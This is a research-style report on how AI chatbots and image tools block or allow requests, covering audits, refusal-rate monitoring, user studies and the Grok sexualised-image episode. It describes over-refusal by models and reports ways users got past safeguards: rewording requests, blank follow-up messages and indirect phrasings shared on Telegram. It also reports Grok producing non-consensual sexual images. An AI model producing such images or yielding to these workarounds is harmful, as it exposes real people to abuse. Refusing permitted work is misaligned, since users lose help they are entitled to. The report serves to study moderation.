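The share of prompts that produced harmful results ranged from 43% for drinking in pregnancy to 64% for vaping. Across models, it ranged from 0% for ChatGPT to 98% for Reve, an image generator from a smaller company, so the choice of tool mattered far more than the subject of the request. Sora produced harmful results for 52% of its video prompts, even though it came from the same company as ChatGPT, and Google's video tool, Flow, did so for 30%.

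Not all of these results are filter failures. An image that makes vaping look healthy may be bad for public health but still comply with the provider's rules, in which case filters were not meant to block it. Some themes were also less clear-cut than others, since a cheerful picture of someone on a sunbed differs little from an ordinary advertisement. The study shows what people could obtain, and a regulator who wanted to reduce the 98% would first have to find out whether Reve had a rule against such images.

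A service's published rules do not establish what it blocks in practice. Riccio, Curto and Oliver compared image services' safety guidelines with their actual behaviour in 2024 and, according to Greene and colleagues, found important differences.

### Headscarves and dresses

SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a small test of which changes to a picture of a person AI tools treated as harmful. Guardian reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked four AI assistants to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman, and the Guardian published the results on 1 October 2026. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab. Gemini first refused, saying the woman had not consented, but uncovered her hair when Bhuiyan asked it to make her look more "western". Anthropic's Claude cannot edit images, and replied that it would not have made this edit anyway.

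ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini removed the habit, and it removed the turban after Bhuiyan reworded the request. But ChatGPT and Grok both refused when Bhuiyan asked them to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT's stated reason for the difference was that only removing the dress would leave the woman's body exposed. Grok then offered a "less explicit version", which might have left the woman in underwear.

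The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so the edits harmed nobody. But a month earlier, the French politician Julien Odoul had posted an AI-altered photograph of a real woman crossing a street. She had been wearing a hijab and a long dress, and the altered image showed her with uncovered hair, a sleeveless top and trousers.

ChatGPT and Grok had similar rules against nudification, which applied to removing the dress but not the headscarf. After the Grok scandal in January 2026, X had announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but this did not apply to exposing hair either. Removing the headscarf, which the rules do not cover, is the part of the edit that matters most to a woman who wears a hijab for religious reasons.

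### No tool is strict about everything

A tool's behaviour on one subject is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. ChatGPT made no harmful health images in the 1,000-prompt study, but it removed the hijab at the first request, while Gemini showed some resistance to removing it. But when Abrar asked for altered Bangladeshi identity cards in *We tested four AI models on fake IDs*, Gemini and Grok produced them with little resistance, while ChatGPT and Claude gave warnings.

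Text chatbots vary in the same way. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbots in long conversations about the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. In about one in three attempts, the chatbot produced harmful content or helped to produce it. When the team put one request to all four, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, and ChatGPT fell in between. Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, although Meta AI had been one of the two most permissive tools in the Tow Center's image test.

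A single chatbot may also treat similar requests differently. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reports on a study by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In the study, Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Donald Trump and King Charles III, but declined to write them about the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or China's leader. Only the name changed between requests, so a test that used only Western leaders would have missed the refusals.

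### Refusals on social issues in 2025

The most systematic evidence about text comes from Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Their system, AI Watchman, sends the same material on 421 topics to several models about every two weeks and publishes the results on a website. Most of the topics came from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and the researchers added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web.

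For each topic, the researchers chose up to ten Wikipedia pages, 3,121 different pages in all, and used the same version of each page throughout. They asked each model to repeat each page. Wikipedia's neutral tone made models less likely to refuse because of insults or explicit language. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in English and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in English and Chinese. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation classifier.

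| | Refused or flagged, all pages | Refused or flagged, topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

The overall refusal rates are low and fairly similar, but the models refused pages on very different subjects. DeepSeek refused nearly a third of the pages on subjects such as censorship in China and the persecution of Uyghurs. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures, especially Biden.

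DeepSeek was also more consistent than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Over the whole period, it switched between repeating and refusing only seven of the English pages and three of the Chinese ones, compared with 173 pages for GPT-4.1 and 62 for GPT-5. Consistency makes a restriction easier to detect, but not more acceptable.

GPT-5's lower rate partly reflects what the researchers counted. They recorded only explicit refusals, and GPT-5 sometimes appeared to comply while leaving out or replacing part of the text. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned the length of the page, even though it repeated more than 380 pages that were longer than one it had refused for its length. Repeating an article is also an unusual request, and a model that will not copy a page about abortion may still answer questions about it.

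### Sudden changes that nobody announced

AI Watchman detected two sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation classifier showed no such increase. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% in the week of 2 September, the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing people to sue distributors of abortion medication. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30% soon afterwards.

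Dai and colleagues suggest that outside pressure may have led OpenAI to change its policy, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. The changes involve few pages. The rise to 20% on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". With ten pages per topic, the increase on Israel would be four pages.

Chance alone can produce changes of this size. If a model refused each of ten pages with an independent probability of 20%, and its training never changed, two rounds of testing would differ by two or more refusals about 39% of the time, and by four or more about 5% of the time. Anyone tracking 421 topics can therefore expect occasional large jumps even when the model has not changed.

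To deal with this problem, the researchers sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page included for comparison. It explicitly refused the main "Abortion" page 88 times and avoided repeating it in the other 12 runs. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds.

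These repeated runs rule out a fluke as the explanation for GPT-4.1's refusals in September. They are weaker evidence of a change, because nobody had run the same pages 100 times in August. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, which seems reasonable. However, timing is the only evidence linking that increase to Texas, and the increase on Israel was not checked with repeated runs.

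### How long an audit stays accurate

What gets blocked depends on the tool and its version, and can change from week to week. This variation can be useful. If one tool blocks a history writer's battlefield scene, another may allow it, and if every provider used the same filter, they would all make the same mistakes. But users can benefit from the variation only if they know about it, and providers seldom announce changes to what they block.

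Stability AI's late change in 2024 is encouraging for regulators in one respect, because it shows that a provider can go from blocking almost nothing to blocking most requests about candidates within a week, without waiting for a new model. Controls can also loosen just as quietly. Two weeks before the midterms, a regulator relying on the Brennan Center's result from April 2026 would have credited Meta AI with a refusal that no longer worked.

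A single audit can easily test a tool at an unrepresentative time. Stability AI's strict period lasted about four of the 18 weeks in the study by Greene and colleagues, so a test in one randomly chosen week would have had roughly a 22% chance of falling within it. A test during that period would have been accurate for that week but misleading about most of the campaign. Results also depend on the interface. In 2024, one audit found that ChatGPT Plus blocked every candidate prompt, while another found that OpenAI's API passed most of them with the names removed.

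Repeating the same prompts solves part of this problem, but the prompts become dated. In November 2024, Greene and colleagues were still sending requests based on headlines from before August, about vice-presidential hopefuls whom Harris had not chosen. They suggest regularly replacing older headlines while keeping the mix of topics steady. An auditor who did this would need to send some old and new prompts side by side for a few weeks. Otherwise, the auditor couldn't tell whether a change in the blocking rate came from the new headlines or from the filter.

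## What users do after a request is rejected

Audits use fixed prompts, so they don't show how people respond to a rejection. If an image tool blocks a history writer's request for a battle scene at a river crossing, the writer might give up on the picture, reword the request, or resend it unchanged, hoping for a different result. The writer might also accept an alternative, such as a riverbank with no casualties, or switch to another tool. The rejection could also affect later work if the writer decides not to ask for battle scenes in the next chapter.

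Chat logs can show only some of these responses. A log shows whether the user sent another message and whether that message repeated, reworded or dropped the request. If the user sent nothing more, the log does not show whether they gave up, opened a new chat, went to a rival product or found a safer answer good enough. Avoidance of a subject is even harder to detect, because the user never writes the prompt.

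### A natural experiment in chat logs

The most detailed evidence on behaviour comes from *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026), which measured how much a refusal reduces the chance that a user continues the conversation. An ordinary experiment would assign refusals at random, which would require the provider to answer some risky prompts that it normally refuses. Companies that build products on another provider's model cannot run such an experiment because they do not control the model's refusals.

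Kireyev instead used the randomness in chat models' replies. When several users send the same prompt, chance partly determines who gets a refusal. For example, ten conversations with the same version of GPT-4 Turbo contained an identically worded request for an episode based on the film *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once.

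The conversations came from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a 2023 research demo where people could try many models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev kept English conversations whose first prompt got at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation classifier, because refusals are concentrated there. A language model labelled whether each first reply was a refusal, and Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message.

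Kireyev estimated the average of *Y*(refused) − *Y*(answered) over the conversations in which the model refused, where *Y* is 1 if the user continues and 0 if not. Only *Y*(refused) can be observed for these conversations, so Kireyev estimated *Y*(answered) with a statistical model that used a prompt's meaning and risk score to predict how likely the user was to continue after an answer. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, the prediction was 29%, and the user left, which lowered the average. A second model estimated how likely each prompt was to be refused. Kireyev used it to give more weight to answered conversations that resembled the refused ones, which corrects some of the first model's errors.

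### Why the raw gap misleads

Comparing everyone who got a refusal with everyone who got an answer can be misleading, because models refuse some kinds of prompt much more than others, and the people who send those prompts may behave differently anyway. Suppose 20% of users with violent prompts and 50% of users with mild prompts continue whether or not the model refuses. If the model refuses 80 of 100 violent prompts and 10 of 100 mild ones, about 23% of the refused users will continue, compared with 45% of the others, even though the refusals had no effect.

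Something close to this happened with Koala-13b, an open chat model from 2023. Its raw gap was also 21 points, but it shrank to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for the prompts, too small to distinguish from zero in these data. The error can also run the other way. In the raw figures for one group of GPT-4o mini users, people who got a refusal were slightly more likely to continue, but the adjusted estimate was a fall of about 5 points, though it too was uncertain.

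### Seven clear falls and six unclear results

Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 groups, each pairing one model with one set of conversations. Thirteen groups had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In the table, "general" means the risky prompts found in a sample of ordinary WildChat traffic, and "risky" means a larger sample of only such prompts.

| Model | Conversations | Change in users continuing (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
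|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
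| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, with no chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven groups, a refusal clearly reduced the share of users who continued, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. Because most people in these collections left after one exchange anyway, this meant a refusal cut the chance of continuing by between a quarter and a half. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, Kireyev's figures imply that about 17% of refused users continued, and that about 34% of them would have continued after an answer. For GPT-4o's risky sample, the figures are about 7% and 10%.

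Among the six unclear results, GPT-4.1 mini's interval is so narrow that any effect on its users must have been tiny, but the intervals for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the risky GPT-4o mini group are wide enough to include a substantial fall.

The effect depends on the users as well as the model. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in one group and 2.9 in the other, so the table does not rank how badly each model refuses. The shrinking effect across the three GPT-4 versions is also hard to interpret, because the intervals overlap and WildChat's users may have changed between 2023 and 2024.

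### Users who tried again

In the 13 groups, 22,242 conversations had a refusal as the first reply. Users sent another message in 3,046 of them, or 14%. Kireyev used a language model to classify those messages and 2,000 others sent after a first reply that was not a refusal. "Escalated" here means that the user tried to trick or pressure the model into complying.

| Next message, if not blank | After a refusal, all 13 groups | After a refusal, GPT-3.5 Turbo group | After an answer, all 13 groups |
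|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or reworded the request | 58.3% | 60.8% | 82.8% |
| Escalated | 19.5% | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Changed the subject | 9.8% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Complained | 8.1% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |

In the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, as across all groups, users retried or escalated the request in 78% of follow-ups to a refusal. They also repeated, refined or escalated the request in 89% of follow-ups to an answer, because asking for a better version is normal, so the 78% figure alone makes persistence after a refusal look more distinctive than it was. But escalation was three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, and complaints were eight times as common. These differences may partly reflect who got refused, since Kireyev did not match the prompts for this comparison, and someone who opens with a manipulative prompt is likely both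 to be refused and to try another trick.

The 78% also covers only people who stayed after a refusal. Retries and verbal escalations make up about 9% of all conversations that began with a refusal.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo group included unusually persistent users. In that group, 41% of follow-ups to a refusal were blank messages, compared with at most 5.5% in any other group. A blank message prompts the model to reply again, and in a spot check the model often then produced what it had refused. The users behind the apparent 8-point rise in continuing seem to have treated a refusal as a minor obstacle. The rise fell to about 2 points when Kireyev compared only conversations from different users.

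Some users who appear to have stopped probably tried again in another conversation. In the three largest WildChat groups, between 77% and 84% of the most closely matched pairs of prompts came from the same network address, so people were often sending nearly the same request in separate conversations. One user asked the same question about a Second World War game twice in a month. The user left the conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo refused and continued the one in which it answered, so anyone who saw only the first might think the refusal had worked.

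### How far these results extend

WildChat and LMSYS attract enthusiasts and people testing models, who may react differently from ordinary customers. The conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025, before OpenAI introduced safe completion. Kireyev looked only at English conversations, and only at the first reply and one further message, so the study cannot show whether people returned the next day or whether those who persisted eventually got what they wanted. A regulator would need to know whether persistence worked to judge whether refusals change what users obtain.

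The method also assumes that once two prompts match in meaning and risk, nothing else affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. In six of the 13 groups, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, but a weaker one could overturn others. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with a different classifier to identify refusals, Vicuna-13b's 7-point fall shrank to 2 points and was no longer clear, while the other six falls persisted.

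Strict controls are the hardest to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that few comparable prompts got an answer. Kireyev therefore had to leave it out of the main results. A word list that always blocks the same prompt would be impossible to study this way, because no user would get the prompt through for comparison.

### How people rate refusals

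Other researchers have asked people what they think of refusals, which is easier to measure than what people do next. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from about 105 people. Participants found brief denials with no reason more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than denials that gave an explanation or redirected the conversation.

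In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the user's purpose matters as well as the wording. They had 480 people in the United States each rate eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The researchers paired each request with an innocent motive and a harmful one and told participants which to imagine. In one case, the user wanted classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to turn against a particular group. Each reply was one of five kinds: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related help, a vague partial answer, or a full answer.

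Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues liked full answers best, whichever motive they were imagining. Their next choice was a partial answer, which lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. How well the reply matched their expectations mattered most, and the imagined motive had a negligible effect overall. But the researchers could not check how seriously people played their parts, and someone pretending to want offensive jokes loses little when the model declines.

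The partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague and contained no statement that the model was declining. Participants may have liked them partly because they did not notice that anything was missing. A provider that relied on these ratings could please users by hiding its refusals. The ratings are also poor evidence of whether a refusal was right, since participants with harmful motives wanted full answers too.

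When Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, the models rarely gave partial answers, which were their least common way of holding back. Six reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial answers lowest too. OpenAI has since used safe-completion training to move its models towards partial answers.

### When explanations stop helping

Giving a reason seems to make occasional refusals more tolerable, but it may do little for frequent ones. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with prewritten replies. The system declined none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Only some groups saw the stated reason, which was that the system had too little information or had found conflicting information.

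Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the reason raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.4 when there were four, an increase that was not statistically significant. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. They did not trust a system's answers more when it sometimes declined to answer.

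These refusals concerned a lack of knowledge, and people might react differently to refusals that cite a safety policy. The explanations were also short and generic. Still, the result suggests a drawback of over-blocking that tests of single prompts would not detect. If a provider rejects a novelist's harmless requests often enough, a polite explanation may no longer reduce the annoyance much, even when a particular rejection is justified.

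### Votes between two replies

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see replies from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to 49,938 comparisons. The classifier separated refusals on ethical grounds from refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current gold prices.

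| Type of reply | Share of comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |

Normal answers won 36% of all their comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. Ethical refusals did much worse than that, and worse than technical refusals. People may accept that a chatbot cannot look something up but resent one that seems to judge their request. Ethical refusals did better when they were longer or engaged with the subject of the prompt. This fits the ratings studies, although length and similarity to the prompt are crude measures of a good explanation.

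Users were somewhat more forgiving when the request was plainly risky. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the prompt and 7% when it did not. About 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to unflagged prompts, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Some of these refusals were probably over-blocking, but 70% is not an error rate because an unflagged prompt may still break a provider's policy.

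A vote in Chatbot Arena is closer to real behaviour than a rating of an imagined situation, but it does not show whether the user would stop using the chatbot. Chatbot Arena also puts the refusal next to another model's reply, so users can easily see what they missed. Someone using a single chatbot cannot make that comparison and may be less annoyed.

Kireyev's logs provide a limited check on whether the wording of a refusal affects what people do next. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced continuing by 17 points and long ones by 10. This difference is in the same direction as the ratings and votes, but the intervals overlap, and a model may give short and long refusals to different kinds of request.

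### Refusals in conversations about mental health

Ratings of single replies don't capture what happens when a person has been confiding in a chatbot for weeks. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal while seeking support.

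Several interviewees felt that the chatbot had misunderstood them. One described how alcohol affected him more as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this patronising. He also felt watched, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side and he was unsure what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user, who was discussing prayer and ritual, was insulted when ChatGPT said it could not break curses for her, which she had not asked it to do.

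Users could also come to dislike the partial answers that participants in experiments preferred. One woman said that flat refusals made her feel ashamed, but she had come to prefer them to replies that gently changed the subject. With a flat refusal, she at least knew that something she had written had triggered the system. The softer replies blended into the conversation and made her doubt the voice she relied on. Zheng and colleagues could not have detected this, because their participants saw each kind of refusal only once.

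Whether suggestions of other help were useful depended on what the person could use. A man who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek assistance, but later decided it was right. The woman who preferred flat refusals was wary of the national crisis line because calling might bring the police to her home. She also had a disability and found advice to take a walk outside distressing. The professionals mostly supported referrals because they did not trust a chatbot to handle a crisis, but one acknowledged that users given only a phone number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up on them". Several wanted the chatbot to ask what the person meant before declining.

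The survey results were less negative than the interviews. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated a set of refusal scenarios at 3.6 on average and professionals at 4.1, both close to the midpoint. Taken together, the two groups expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. The scenarios came mostly from online complaints, and the participants chose to take part, so neither the survey nor the interviews can show how common harmful refusals are. They are useful for showing how people react in cases where a log would record only that the user sent no further messages.

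### Thin evidence on image tools

Much less is known about what people do after an image tool rejects a prompt. The available accounts are mostly complaints, such as the Reddit posts that Gao, Chen and colleagues examined in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*. People who reword a prompt and carry on have little reason to post about it.

Findings about text may not apply to images. People often repeat an image prompt that worked, because each attempt produces a different picture, so a repeat is weaker evidence of persistence. A short block notice also gives the user less information than a refusal in a chat. And if a rejection carries over to later image requests, as DeVilling found in ChatGPT, the user may have to leave the conversation to get any picture, and in a log this would look like giving up.

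Someone with access to a provider's records could probably run a study like Kireyev's on images. Greene and colleagues found that OpenAI's image service blocked requests inconsistently, and such inconsistency would let researchers compare blocked and unblocked versions of the same request.

### Avoiding the subject next time

People whose requests on a subject are rejected several times may stop making them. This self-censorship would make a control point look more accurate than it is, because the provider would record fewer wrongful rejections while users lost permitted work. If a teacher stopped asking for pictures of war, for example, no false positive rate would include the requests the teacher didn't make.

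Direct evidence of lasting self-censorship is scarce. In a related study, *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to build a statistical model in which refusals can affect both which chatbot people choose and whether they write a safe or a risky prompt. But it is hard to tell from votes between pairs of replies whether a particular person became more cautious after a refusal.

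The interviews by Tang and colleagues suggest why this avoidance might happen. A person who feels watched has a reason to say less, and one psychologist described a similar reaction to human therapists. When she has to act on a client's suicidal intentions, the client often resolves not to tell her anything again. She can try to rebuild trust over later sessions, but she doubted a chatbot could. Some users instead came to accept the refusals, and one took her questions to Gemini.

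Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange. The failures were errors, not refusals, and they may not have caused the departures, since many people may have needed the chatbot only once.

A better test would use refusals that depended partly on chance. It would follow the refused users for several weeks and measure whether they returned to the subject more or less often than similar users who got an answer. WildChat's records include dates and hashed IP addresses, so someone could attempt this with existing data, although several people may share an address. Researchers would also need to find out whether users who stopped asking had lost interest, become cautious or switched to another tool.

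## Whether blocking requests in one tool reduces harm

A block in one tool prevents harm only if the user does not get the same content some other way. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to an image tool and asks for a picture of her in her underwear. If the tool rejects the request but a specialist website makes the picture five minutes later, the colleague is no better off.

### A model of displacement

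Let *b* be the share of harmful requests that a tool blocks. Of the blocked requests, a share *r* succeeds when the user tries again in the same tool, and a separate share *s* succeeds in another tool. If every request succeeded before the tool began blocking, blocking reduces harm by a fraction *b*(1 − *r* − *s*).

With the invented values *b* = 0.9, *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3, the tool blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests. Users still get 180 of the blocked images by retrying and 270 from another tool, and the filter misses the other 100 requests. They end up with 550 images instead of 1,000, so harm falls by 45% even though the tool blocks 90% of requests.

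A better filter would help only a little in this example. If the tool blocked 99% of harmful requests, harm would fall by 49.5%. If alternatives became harder to find, so that *s* dropped from 0.3 to 0.1, harm would fall by 63% with the original filter.

The formula treats all images as equally harmful. If an image from another tool does *k* times as much harm as the one it replaces, harm falls by *b*(1 − *r* − *ks*). A picture made in private and never shared may do less harm than one posted under the victim's photograph. With *k* = 0.5, harm falls by 58.5%. But a specialist site may produce a full nude where the first tool would have produced a bikini picture. With *k* = 3, the block would increase harm by 9%.

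The model also assumes a fixed number of requests, but a free and highly visible tool can create demand. Many of the people it later blocks would never otherwise have looked for one, so *s* may be small for them.

### Millions of edited photographs in nine days

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social media platform X. In late 2025, anyone could reply to a photograph there and ask Grok to alter it, and the account posted the result publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts. Plain requests to put a woman in a bikini worked, so users did not have to get around a safeguard.

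xAI had added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's website in August 2025, and requests to undress people on X increased through December. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for the New York Times, found that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. That was about 14 times the 311,762 it had produced in the previous nine days.

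The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate made a broader estimate that included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. That share implies a total of about 3 million sexualised images.

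The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of more than 23,000 in total. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The overall figure of 3 million depends more on the definition, because the Center counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as sexual poses, whether or not the person had agreed to the picture. The 3 million therefore probably includes some images that people made by editing photographs of themselves.

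X responded on 9 January by limiting image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers (Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January). On 14 January, X said it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*).

### The fall on X

AI Forensics sampled Grok's images on X before and after the restrictions. The first sample, from 25 December to 1 January, contained 20,000 images collected without filtering by content. People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people were women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. By 13 and 14 January, the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%.

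The number of such images on X probably fell by even more than their share did. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users carried on at the same rate and nobody new subscribed, there would be 22 images after the paywall for every 100 before it. At most about two of those 22 would show someone in minimal attire, compared with 53 of the original 100, a fall of roughly 96%. The actual fall could be smaller, because some people may have subscribed to keep using the feature.

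A sample of finished images on X measures *b* and *r* together, because it includes images that people obtained on a third attempt, but it cannot measure *s*. With the invented values above, harmful images from the tool that blocks requests would fall by *b*(1 − *r*), or 72%, while overall harm would fall by only 45%.

The dates make it hard to say which restriction caused the fall. AI Forensics collected its second sample on 13 and 14 January, and X announced the block on the 14th, so the block could explain the whole fall only if X had switched it on before announcing it. The paywall, another possible cause, would have reduced the number of images, but it would have changed the share in minimal attire only if paying users requested different kinds of images. Since the share fell so far, X had probably added some kind of safeguard by then, as AI Forensics also concluded.

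Users may also have changed their requests even without a new safeguard. The fashion for bikini pictures might have faded after the holidays. Musk had warned on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and several governments had opened investigations. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the restriction's effect from these other influences unless it also tracks something the restriction did not affect.

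Differences between countries could provide that comparison. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and X said it would add further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, but did not name those places. If visits to nudification sites rose in Malaysia and Indonesia after 12 January but not in similar neighbouring countries, displacement would be a likely explanation. If visits stayed level, most of the blocked users had probably given up or found a way to keep using Grok. Researchers would need weekly traffic figures for each country and may also need data from X. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into sexualised images on the platform by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group.

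Even on X, counting bikini images missed part of the problem. Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The difference may matter little to a woman who consented to neither kind of image.

### Images from Grok's app and website

Users could also get around X's restrictions by using Grok's own website and app, where the restrictions did not apply. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok from 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who appeared to be minors. These conversations may not represent all use of Grok, but they show that explicit images remained available five days after X announced its block.

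Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to Grok and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 17 of those cases, a reporter had told it that the image would be used to degrade the person.

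In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). With so few prompts, chance could explain the difference between the rounds. Only seven of the failed requests produced a message that the request was inappropriate. Others got no response, a generic error or a picture of somebody else, so a user might well have mistaken a block for a technical fault and tried again.

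Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every prompt. Someone blocked on X would therefore have gained little by taking a plain request to another major chatbot. In January 2026, the easiest alternative to Grok on X was Grok's own app.

Later checks also found gaps. When a reporter from The Verge uploaded photographs of himself, Grok edited them to remove clothing. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* adds that this was free in the app, on the website and through the chatbot interface on X, and that the website did not require an account. The paywall had covered only one of several ways to reach the same model.

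In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos on Grok's site, some of them photorealistic, including pictures of the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), users had learned to describe intimate scenes indirectly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI said it had new safeguards against explicit non-consensual deepfakes, and that the material WIRED had asked about disappeared soon afterwards.

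Journalists who look for failures will usually find some, so these checks cannot establish how often Grok still complied in June. The need for indirect wording suggests that some filter was working, since nobody had needed it in December. It also suggests that *r* can rise over time, because once one user shares a wording that works, hundreds of others can copy it. The *Briefing* from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, mentions Telegram users exchanging tips on getting convincing images out of Grok.

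### Investigations and lawsuits

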